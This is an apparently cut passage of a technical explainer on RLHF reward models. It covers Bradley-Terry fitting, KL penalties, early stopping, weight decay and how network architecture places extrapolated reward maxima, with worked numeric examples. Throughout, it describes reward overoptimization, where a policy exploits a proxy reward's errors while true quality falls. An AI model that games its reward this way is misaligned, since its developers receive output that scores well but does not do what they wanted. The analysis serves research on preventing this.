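# Weight decay, smoothness penalties, KL anchoring and early stopping as limits on extrapolated reward maxima

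## Background: learned rewards and two places to set a limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today most often a language model, towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and mark the better one. Developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to these judgements so that it can score any output, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. This second step searches for the maximum of the reward model, which is an estimate from a limited set of comparisons. The estimate is most reliable close to those comparisons, but its highest values can lie far from them, and a strong optimizer tends to find those values. Practitioners use weight decay, smoothness penalties, KL penalties and early stopping, among other methods, to keep the search from ending there.

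### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), asking for comparisons because people had trouble giving consistent absolute grades. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of instruction-following models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward model in that work is a language model with its last layer removed, modified to output a single number.

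To get from "this one is better" to a number, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses to it, and r(x, y) for the score of a response. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

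Training then consists of choosing the network's weights so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the response that the labeler preferred and y⁻ for the one the labeler rejected, the Bradley-Terry loss is

L(r) = −E[ ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ],

where E is the average over the pairs in the dataset. A pair that the network puts in the right order by one point adds 0.31 to the sum behind this average, and a pair in the wrong order by one point adds 1.31. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, puts it, this is logistic regression on differences between rewards.

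The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. A raw score of 5 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers set the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT developers shifted the scores so that responses written by labelers averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues gave the scores a mean of zero and a variance of one on outputs of the original language model. Doubling every score, however, would change the loss, because a predicted preference probability of 73% would become 88%. Since the loss is sensitive to the scale of the scores but not to their zero point, the height of a reward maximum is meaningful when measured relative to a baseline.

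The loss also doesn't depend on the scores of responses that appear in no comparison, so two networks can agree on every labelled pair and differ greatly on other responses. Zhao gives the example of a medical question with two answers, one cautious and explicit about uncertainty, the other shorter but missing an important caveat. The label records that the rater preferred the first, but not how much they valued caution or brevity, or which of two much longer answers they would have picked. The network still assigns scores that imply answers to these questions, and those scores depend on its architecture, its starting weights and any regularization its developers used.

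### Training a policy on the score

The second stage trains the language model as a policy, a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. The policy usually starts as a copy of a model already trained on example responses. Developers keep a frozen copy of this starting model as the reference policy, π₀. In each training iteration, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes responses with better-than-expected scores more probable.

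Developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons, but then use it to train a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names this mismatch as a possible cause of poor policies. A reward model can be right about nearly all pairs in a test set and still badly misjudge a few odd responses, which matter a great deal once an optimizer searches for the highest score. Ziegler and colleagues also point out that when the comparisons come from π₀ and the trained policy has moved far from it, the reward model has to score a kind of text absent from its training data.

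The usual remedy is a charge for moving away, which requires a measure of how far the policy has moved. The standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

with the sum running over all responses y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the number of times more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference. KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

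Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, a plain one and an ornate one, and that the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. The density ratios are 0.56 for the plain response and 5 for the ornate one, and the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

The measure is not symmetric, and exchanging the two distributions gives 0.37. The order used in RLHF puts the policy first, which penalizes some changes much more than others. A policy that never gives the ornate response is 0.11 nats from the reference, while a policy that always gives it is 2.30 nats away. More generally, Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty is large where the new model puts high probability on text that has low probability under the reference model. Summing over all possible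 texts is infeasible, so developers sample responses from the policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

The usual objective for the policy is the expected reward minus the divergence, with a coefficient β that sets the price of a nat:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π₀).

If the ornate response scores two points more than the plain one, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the expected reward by 0.8. This change improves the objective at β = 1, where the penalty grows by 0.51, but worsens it at β = 2, where the penalty grows by 1.02. The best policy under this objective has a simple closed form. Instead of fixing β, developers can adjust it during training to hold the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their runs.

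Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, it stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labelers had not been asked to judge. Only the reason about the reward model's valid range concerns errors in the reward. A KL penalty can therefore be useful in training even if it does little to limit extrapolated maxima. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use some version of it.

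### Overoptimization and the gold reward

The score being optimized is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality developers care about. The two usually rise together for a while. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the mechanism as a drift in which strong optimization pushes the policy into regions of output space where the reward model has little training data and superficial signs of quality dominate the score. An extrapolated maximum is a maximum of the proxy reward in such a region.

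Some failures of this kind don't involve extrapolation. Labelers may consistently approve of an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, and Wang and colleagues count these among the habits that a policy learns to exploit. The reward model then fits its data accurately, but the data are a poor guide to quality, so keeping the policy close to the data will not fix the problem.

Detecting overoptimization requires measuring the true reward, and asking people again at every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a second, larger reward model. They took the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 100,000 of these comparisons, a tenth of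 them held back for validation, to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and recorded both scores along the way to see where they diverged. In earlier work, Christiano and colleagues had replaced human judges with the known score of a game or robot task in some experiments, and Ziegler and colleagues had used a classifier of product reviews. However, the gold reward is only another network's output. The proxy and gold models share an architecture, and the labels contain no human inconsistency, so the gap between proxy and gold scores may not resemble the gap between a reward model and human judgments.

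### Limits on the reward and limits on the optimizer

A limit can be set in two places. A reward-side limit changes the function that the optimizer maximizes. Examples are weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights towards zero during training; penalties on the reward model's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its score can change per unit of distance in its input; and training the model to give low scores to unfamiliar responses. Christiano and colleagues used several regularizers on the reward model. They penalized the squared size of the weights and tuned the penalty so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In some tasks they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and they averaged the scores of several networks. The tuning rule shows that the penalty was meant to improve predictions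 on comparisons like those already collected. Whether it also restrains the scores of responses unlike any in the collection is a separate question. Later practice has mostly done without such measures, and Lambert reports that most reward models have no regularization beyond their standard loss.

An optimizer-side limit restricts which policies training reaches without changing the reward function. The best-known example is the KL penalty, and the simplest is early stopping, which ends training before the policy has gone too far. The KL penalty is an optimizer-side limit even when developers implement it, as they often do, by subtracting β ln(π/π₀) from the score of each response. The subtracted term depends on the policy's current probabilities and changes with every update, while the reward model's own scores and maxima stay the same. The distinction matters in practice when someone uses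 the same reward model in another way, for instance by drawing a hundred responses from a model and keeping the one with the top score. Any smoothness built into the reward model carries over to this new use, but a KL penalty from an earlier training run offers no protection.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summarization. This extends the data towards the policy, whereas a limit keeps the policy near the existing data. Wang and colleagues argue that neither kind of limit is enough alone, because weaker optimization does not fix an unreliable reward, and a reshaped reward will still fail under sufficiently aggressive optimization. This is a reasonable expectation, but how much each limit contributes has to be measured, and it depends on how the limit changes the maximum.

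### Height, location and reachability

Suppose that all labeled responses have between 50 and 300 words and that labelers mostly preferred the longer response in each pair. The reward model learns a score that rises by one point per hundred words, even at lengths beyond the data. The longest response the policy can produce, at 3,000 words, therefore scores 27 points more than a 300-word response, although no reader wants it.

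The maximum learned reward here is 27 points above the scores of the best responses in the data. A regularizer that divided every score by three would reduce this gap to 9 points.

The highest-scoring response is 3,000 words long, and reducing all scores by the same factor doesn't change that. To move the maximum, a limit has to change the order of the scores, for example by making them fall as length increases beyond 300 words. The highest-scoring response would then resemble the data.

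Whether the optimizer reaches the reward maximum depends on the KL penalty as well as the reward. Suppose the reference policy nearly always writes about 300 words and produces the 3,000-word response once in a million times, ignoring the lengths in between. A policy that always gave the long response would have a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the reference. At β = 1, the penalty of 13.8 is smaller than the reward gain of 27, so the optimizer still favors the long response. If the scores are cut to a third, the gain falls to 9 and the optimizer does better to stay with short responses. The cut changes what the optimizer reaches by lowering the maximum, without moving it. Tripling β instead would have the same effect on the best policy, which depends only on the ratio of reward to β.

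Reachability also depends on the course of training, because the algorithm learns only from responses that the policy generates. In a run of two million samples, the number that Ziegler and colleagues used, an unchanged reference policy would produce the long response about twice. A policy can reach that response much more easily if it can lengthen its answers a little at a time and score higher at each step.

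## Where a learned reward has its maximum

The 3,000-word response in the last example scored highest because the reward model continued a straight line past the end of its data. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) always do this far enough from their data. A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is a set of weighted sums joined by on-off switches. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this structure to prove that classifiers become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from anything they were trained on. Most of the proof also applies to rewards.

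### Why the outermost piece is a straight line

A network with N ReLUs maps an input vector x to a score r(x). If we fix which units are on, each of those passes its input along unchanged, and the rest output zero. The network is then a chain of weighted sums, which combine into a single one, r(x) = a·x + c.

Each unit switches on or off where its input crosses zero. The network inputs that share one on-off pattern therefore satisfy N linear inequalities and form a region with flat sides. Each region is convex, meaning the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. There are at most 2^N patterns, so there are finitely many regions.

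Now follow a ray from the origin through the points tv, where v is a fixed direction and t grows. The ray passes from region to region, but it can't come back to one it has left, because convexity would put the whole stretch between the two visits inside that region. With finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must at some distance T enter its last one. From there on,

r(tv) = (a·v) t + c for all t ≥ T.

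The score rises without limit if a·v is positive, falls without limit if it is negative, and levels off if it is zero.

A network with two units and a single input number shows these cases. Let r(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5 max(0, x − 2). Below 0, both units are off and the score is flat. The score rises with slope 1 between 0 and 2 and with slope 0.5 above 2, so it has no maximum. If the second coefficient were −1.5 instead of −0.5, the score would fall above 2, and its maximum would be 2, at x = 2.

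Real inputs usually have limits, such as a range of pixel values or a maximum response length. A linear function that isn't constant reaches its maximum over a region only on the boundary. The reward's maximum therefore lies either at a corner where pieces meet, as in the second version of the example, or at the edge of the domain. Labelled examples can create a peak within the data by forcing the slope to turn from up to down. There are no examples to do this beyond the data, so a reward that is still rising where the data stop tends to have its maximum at the edge of the domain.

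Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, even though they had trained all their networks with weight decay. Most images scaled up this way have impossible pixel values. But even when the researchers forced the values back into the permitted range, the ordinary networks gave more than 98% of the images a confidence above 95%.

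### Trained networks and smoother units

The argument about regions gives no estimate of T, and in principle the last straight piece could begin very far away. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) examines how training affects this distance. It proves that for two-layer ReLU networks of infinite width, trained by gradient descent on squared error, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error proportional to 1/t. In the paper's experiments with finite networks, predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. Linear fits to these predictions always had an R² above 0.99, across different depths, widths and learning rates.

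Linear extrapolation is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues proved that their networks recover a linear function everywhere if they have enough training data in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one coordinate of the training inputs was constant or always had the same sign. They connect this to missing combinations of features, as in a photo collection where camels appear only in deserts. Preference data have similar gaps. If every long answer in a dataset is also thorough, the comparisons don't determine the score of a long but empty answer.

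Current language models mostly use smooth units such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. A single GELU is nearly flat on one side and nearly linear on the other, but a network of GELUs can keep rising in both directions. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) describes a network with 64 hidden GELUs trained on x² for inputs between −3 and 3. The 34 units with positive input weights determined the slope far to the right, and the 30 with negative input weights determined it far to the left. The final slopes were +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so the output rose in both directions. It reached about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,200 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with different widths and starting weights, 14 diverged on both sides. In the exception, all the input weights ended up positive, and the output returned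 to a constant on the left.

Networks of sigmoid or tanh units, which have bounded outputs, do level off. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves for one input that these networks approach a constant exponentially fast outside the training interval. This limits how high the maximum can be, but the maximum can still lie outside the data. In the experiment on x², a sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the largest value in its training range was 9.

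### Networks that fall back to a constant

Some large networks instead move towards a single prediction as inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this in networks trained on eight datasets of images and text. The predictions moved towards a value close to the best prediction that a network could make without seeing its input. The researchers traced this to the later layers, where the weights respond to a small set of directions that training inputs share. Unfamiliar inputs have less of their strength in those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

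In one of their experiments, a network learned to predict the reward for assigning an image to one of ten classes or abstaining, with +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing blindly earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. As the images got noisier, the predicted rewards drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and an agent that chose the option with the highest prediction abstained more often. If reward models for text behaved this way, extrapolated maxima would be rare.

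The tendency of outputs to move toward a constant may not help under optimization, because Kang and colleagues measured averages over inputs that nobody had selected for their scores, whereas an optimizer selects inputs for high scores. When they altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, the signal in the later layers grew and the outputs moved further from the constant than they did on ordinary digits. Another exception, which was less deliberate, was a network that estimated ages from photographs. It predicted higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, so a search for high predicted ages would have found noisy images. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

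The other reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. There is therefore no best constant for the score to return to, and the last layer's bias gets no training signal. Whether unfamiliar responses score below or above familiar ones would then depend on the starting weights and on how the familiar responses' scores spread around that bias.

Normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to a standard size, also prevent its output from growing without limit. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. Without normalization, the output averaged over random starting weights has no upper limit for some finite datasets. A single layer normalization anywhere in the network bounds this average over all inputs,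 for every dataset. Small networks with two hidden layers behaved as predicted. The outputs of the plain networks continued the trend at the edge of their data, while those of the normalized networks soon flattened out. On proteins larger than any in the training set, networks with normalization explained 50% of the variance in the target and those without it explained 31%, although both were almost equally accurate on proteins of sizes seen in training.

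The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that some of the weights that fit a training set equally well produce arbitrarily large outputs, even with normalization. They add that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the conflicting results by limiting the claim of divergence to networks with an unbounded output and no normalization. They also note that high-dimensional inputs favor the return to a constant. On this account, a reward model for text belongs mainly with the bounded cases, because transformers, the networks behind language models, contain many normalization layers.

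### A ceiling on a transformer's score

For a typical reward model the ceiling follows from a few lines of algebra. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), modern language models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use a form of normalization called RMSNorm. Write h for the vector of d numbers that the transformer has computed at the last token of a response. RMSNorm divides h by its root mean square,

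RMS(h) = √( (h₁² + … + h_d²) / d ),

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain gᵢ. The root mean square is the length of h divided by √d, so the vector n = h / RMS(h) has length √d regardless of the size of h. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, describe this as forcing it onto a sphere. Many implementations add a small constant under the root to avoid division by zero, as in the definition in *LEMON* (2023), and this can only make the result shorter.

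If g_max is the largest gain in absolute value, the vector after the gains has a length of at most g_max √d. The reward model's last step, its head, multiplies this vector by a weight vector w and adds a constant b. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, which gives

|r − b| ≤ ‖w‖ · g_max · √d.

Nadaf (2026) analyses a model of this form, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models. The model's hidden vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so √d is 64. If the head had length 1 and the largest gain were 1, every score would lie within 64 points of b. A linear head considered alone has unbounded scores, which is how *CRISP* (2026) describes the scores of the reward models it trains from Qwen3. But if the head reads the vector after the final RMSNorm, the scores are bounded for any fixed weights.

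Other designs need a modified formula. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) uses a head with two layers and a SiLU between them. A SiLU never increases a number's absolute value, so if this head also reads a normalized vector, the bound becomes ‖w₂‖ (‖W₁‖ g_max √d + ‖b₁‖). Here W₁ and b₁ are the first layer's weights and constants, w₂ is the second layer's weights, and ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ can lengthen a vector.

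Such a ceiling is a weak limit in practice. A lead of ten points corresponds to a preference probability of 99.995%, and Nadaf found average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 points between preferred and rejected responses, depending on the type of pair. So a range of 128 points leaves ample room above the best responses in the data. Doubling the weights w also doubles the ceiling.

The algebra also allows the maximum to lie far from the data. The score would be highest if n pointed in the same direction as the vector with coordinates wᵢgᵢ. Perhaps no text produces exactly that direction, but the texts that come closest score highest, and they may be quite unlike any response a labeler has compared.

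### What "far" means for text

Text cannot move along a ray without limit, as the inputs in the ray argument can, because a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as one of a fixed list of vectors. If length is capped, the number of possible responses is finite, so at least one must have the highest score. Finding it by enumeration is infeasible for responses of ordinary length, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10^5107 sequences of 1,000 tokens.

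When responses are limited to a single token, a reward model's maximum can be found by scoring every token. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian et al., 2025) did this for ten open reward models, with vocabularies of about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, using a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. Most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. A small model based on Gemma 2 gave high scores to "love", "felicity" and "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012. A model from the same developer based on Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest. In a related test, the models ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach". These last two models were both among the top twenty on RewardBench, which tests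 whether reward models order pairs of responses correctly. Good accuracy on pairs evidently doesn't guarantee a sensible maximum, even in a space small enough to search completely. Long responses are too numerous to enumerate, so this method can't show how much odder their maxima are.

Whether such a maximum is far from the data depends on how distance is measured. Counting changed tokens is simple, but adding a single "not" can reverse a labeler's judgment. Distance between hidden vectors better reflects the reward head's input, but it depends on the network and changes during training.

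A third option is to measure distance by probability, so that a response is far from the data if the process that produced the compared responses would hardly ever produce anything like it. Raw probability is a poor measure because every long text is improbable. An ordinary response of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about 10^−157. The density ratio avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same response. When the comparisons come from the reference policy, a high density ratio means that the trained policy favors something the data rarely contain. This measure suits optimizer-side limits, while limits on smoothness need a distance between individual inputs.

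### A one-dimensional example

With a single number as the response, the different meanings of distance coincide and every quantity can be worked out by hand. Suppose that a policy chooses a number x between −10 and 10, and that the true reward is

R(x) = 2x − x².

It has its maximum at x = 1, where it equals 1. The reference policy draws x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The data for the reward model come from the same distribution. (The range cuts off its tails only at 20 standard deviations, which makes no practical difference.)

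Let the reward model be a straight line, standing in for the outermost piece of a network, and fit it by least squares to the true rewards. Its slope is the covariance of x and R(x) divided by the variance of x. The term 2x contributes a slope of 2, and the term x² contributes nothing because the data are symmetric around zero. The intercept is the average of R(x), which is −0.25. The proxy reward is therefore

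r(x) = 2x − 0.25.

This model fits the data well, accounting for 89% of the variance of the true reward. The larger of two different numbers has the higher true reward whenever their sum is below 2, which holds for 99.8% of pairs drawn from the data, so a test on held-out comparisons would find almost no errors.

| x | Distance from the data's mean, in standard deviations | Proxy reward | True reward |
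|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.75 | −15 |
| 10 | 20 | 19.75 | −80 |

The proxy reaches its maximum of 19.75 at x = 10, where the true reward is −80. An optimizer that starts at 0 and moves right improves both rewards until x = 1. Past that point the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising, which is overoptimization. Beyond x = 2.12, the true reward is lower than the reference policy's average of −0.25. Weight decay would reduce the slope of the proxy line, and a KL penalty would limit how far the policy moves along it.

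The straight line is a deliberate simplification. About 2% of the data lie above x = 1, and a flexible network with thousands of accurate labels could learn from them that the reward turns down. Its rightmost piece would then slope downwards, and its maximum would be close to the true one. With a few dozen labels, there might be no examples beyond the peak, and then nothing in the data would make the network's predictions turn down.

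## Weight decay and other limits on the size of reward scores

In the one-dimensional example, nothing restrained the slope of the proxy reward, and the line rose to 19.75 at the edge of the range. Weight decay lowers slopes by shrinking the weights that produce them. In its classic form, L2 regularization, developers add the squared size of the weights to the training loss and minimize

L(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²,

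where θ is the list of the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With learning rate η, a step of plain gradient descent becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ − η ∇L(θ),

so each step shrinks every weight by the same fraction on top of the usual update.

Developers mostly train language models with variants of Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. If the L2 term is part of the loss, Adam divides the shrinkage by this estimate too, so weights with large gradients shrink less. AdamW uses decoupled weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ in a separate step, so they all shrink by the same proportion.

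### A lower slope with the same maximum

Suppose we fit the straight line again, this time adding λa² to the mean squared error, where a is the slope. This is ridge regression. The covariance of x with the true reward is 0.5 and the variance of x is 0.25, so the slope becomes

a = 0.5 / (0.25 + λ).

| λ | Slope | Highest proxy reward | Where it lies | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 19.75 | x = 10 | −80 |
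| 0.25 | 1 | 9.75 | x = 10 | −80 |
| 2.25 | 0.2 | 1.75 | x = 10 | −80 |
| 24.75 | 0.02 | −0.05 | x = 10 | −80 |

The slope stays positive for every finite λ, so the maximum stays at x = 10. The order of any two responses doesn't change, so each of these lines classifies the same 99.8% of comparisons correctly.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant c and adding a constant b doesn't change which response scores highest, because c·r(y₁) + b is greater than c·r(y₂) + b exactly when r(y₁) is greater than r(y₂). The same is true of any other strictly increasing transformation. Someone who draws a hundred responses and keeps the one with the top score gets the same response before and after. Rescaling does affect how easily a policy can reach high-scoring responses under a KL penalty, because halving the scores has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty coefficient β.

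Some training algorithms undo the rescaling. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as described in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), draws several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. Halving all the scores also halves the standard deviation, so the training signal doesn't change.

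The maximizer can move if only one part of a reward shrinks. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) adds a second term to the score of an ordinary reward model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y).

Each φᵢ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the response has some property, such as a judgmental tone. The weights wᵢ are the only numbers to fit. Smaller weights give the rules less influence relative to the reward model, so a response that breaks a rule but gets a high score from the reward model may get the highest total score.

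How much weight decay shrinks the scores depends on the network's architecture. In a ten-layer ReLU network with no bias terms, shrinking every weight by 10% multiplies the output by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In a transformer, RMSNorm discards the size of its input, so shrinking all the contributions to that input by the same proportion doesn't change the score. The score's scale depends directly on the head's weights and the final RMSNorm's gains, which also limit how large the score can get. Training code often exempts the gains from decay.

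### How decay can move the maximum

Weight decay rarely shrinks all weights by the same proportion. In ridge regression with uncorrelated features, the penalty multiplies each slope by v / (v + λ), where v is the variance of that feature in the data and λ is the strength of the penalty. Features that hardly vary among the labelled responses lose most of their influence.

Weight decay can bring the maximum closer to the data. Suppose a response consists of two numbers, x with a standard deviation of 0.5 and z with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy can choose any point within a distance of 10 from the origin. Without decay, the reward score has a slope of 2 in both x and z, so its maximum is at x = z = 7.1, which is 71 standard deviations out in z. With λ = 0.25, the slopes fall to 1 in x and 0.077 in z, and the maximum moves to x = 9.97, z = 0.77. This is still at the edge of the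 range, but it is less than 8 standard deviations out in z and about 20 in x.

The same mechanism can also push the maximum away from the data. Suppose the reward model of the original example has x² as a second feature, so it can represent the true reward 2x − x² exactly. Without decay, the fitted maximum is at x = 1, the true maximum. The variance of x² in the data is 0.125, half that of x, so decay shrinks the coefficient of x² by a larger proportion than that of x. At λ = 0.25, the fitted reward is x − x²/3 plus a constant. Its maximum has fallen from 1 to 0.58 but has moved to x = 1.5, where the true reward is lower than at x = 1. As λ grows further, the maximum approaches x = 2, where the true reward is 0.

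For comparisons, we can see the change of direction in the condition for an optimum. Let the score be a weighted sum w·h of fixed features h, and write h⁺ and h⁻ for the features of the preferred and the rejected response. Setting the gradient of the penalized Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives

w = (1/λ) E[ σ(−Δ) (h⁺ − h⁻) ], where Δ = w·h⁺ − w·h⁻.

Under strong decay, all the scores are close together, so σ(−Δ) is about one half for every pair and w points along the average difference between preferred and rejected responses. Under weak decay, pairs with a large margin contribute almost nothing, so the hardest pairs, which may include mislabelled ones, determine the direction of w.

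Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, study weight decay in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. They note that multiplying the weight vector by a positive number leaves the boundary unchanged, so small weights are no better in themselves. But training with L2 decay brought the weights close to the difference between the average three and the average seven. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to a quarter of its range, the error rate was 99% for an earlier classifier and 64% for one with strong L2 decay. The error rate on unaltered images was higher with strong decay, at about 4% compared with 1.6%. An attacker who alters pixels to raise a score resembles an optimizer searching a reward model, although this attacker stays close to a real image. Decay seems less protective far from the data, since Hein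 and colleagues trained all their overconfident networks with it.

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, for which zero is an odd target. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, added a reward head to a small language model that still had to generate text. They argue that decay towards zero can make such a model forget what it has learned, and they replaced the penalty with

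(λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the original weights. Strong decay towards zero eventually removes the differences between scores. A strong pull towards θ₀ keeps the pretrained features and lets the head choose among them. Since pretraining covers far more text than any preference dataset, these features may extrapolate better, but Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović tested the method on language benchmarks and did not search for extreme rewards. The head itself has no pretrained weights, so it still needs another target, such as zero.

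### How much decay reward models get

Ordinary weight decay is very weak at the learning rates used in fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of up to eight billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons in batches of 128, or 400 steps per pass. The peak learning rate for the largest models was 2 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, decoupled weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1, a common choice in pretraining, would shrink the weights by at most 400 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1, or 0.008%, in one pass. Halving them in one pass would take a coefficient of nearly 900. By the same calculation, the penalty of Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, with a coefficient of 0.5 over 23,040 steps, would pull the weights about 2% of the way back to their original values.

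A brief literature search found no experiment that varied only the weight decay of a neural reward model and measured the true reward of the resulting policies. Such an experiment would also have to adjust β to the scale of the scores. Otherwise, it couldn't separate the effect of a better ordering of responses from the effect of a stronger KL penalty.

Developers have reported how they chose the weight decay coefficient. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* used the largest weight decay that did not increase its linear model's error rate on held-out comparisons. Christiano and colleagues tuned their coefficient based on the gap between held-out and training loss. Both rules rely on comparisons like those in the training set. In the one-dimensional example, the error rate is the same for every λ, so the first rule would allow any amount of decay, and the maximum would remain at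 x = 10.

### Why scores keep growing

If the preferred response leads by Δ points, the Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is ln(1 + e^(−Δ)). It falls to 0.0067 for a lead of 5 and 0.000045 for a lead of 10, but it never reaches zero. If a network orders every training pair correctly, as a large network with one label per pair often can, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 increases every lead and reduces every loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite scale, and training keeps pushing the scores apart, although more and more slowly.

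Weight decay makes the optimal lead finite. If a single weight s determines the lead, the penalized loss ln(1 + e^(−s)) + (λ/2)s² has its minimum where σ(−s) = λs. Reducing λ tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, raises the lead only from 3.4 to 5.2.

Label noise has a similar effect. If people choose the same response in 90% of repeated comparisons, the loss is lowest when that response leads by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points. Label smoothing imitates this disagreement by treating each label as wrong with a small probability ε. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović prove that the lead then converges to ln((1 − ε)/ε). They used ε = 0.1 in a variant of the loss that treats the two responses separately, which draws preferred scores towards +2.2 and rejected scores towards −2.2.

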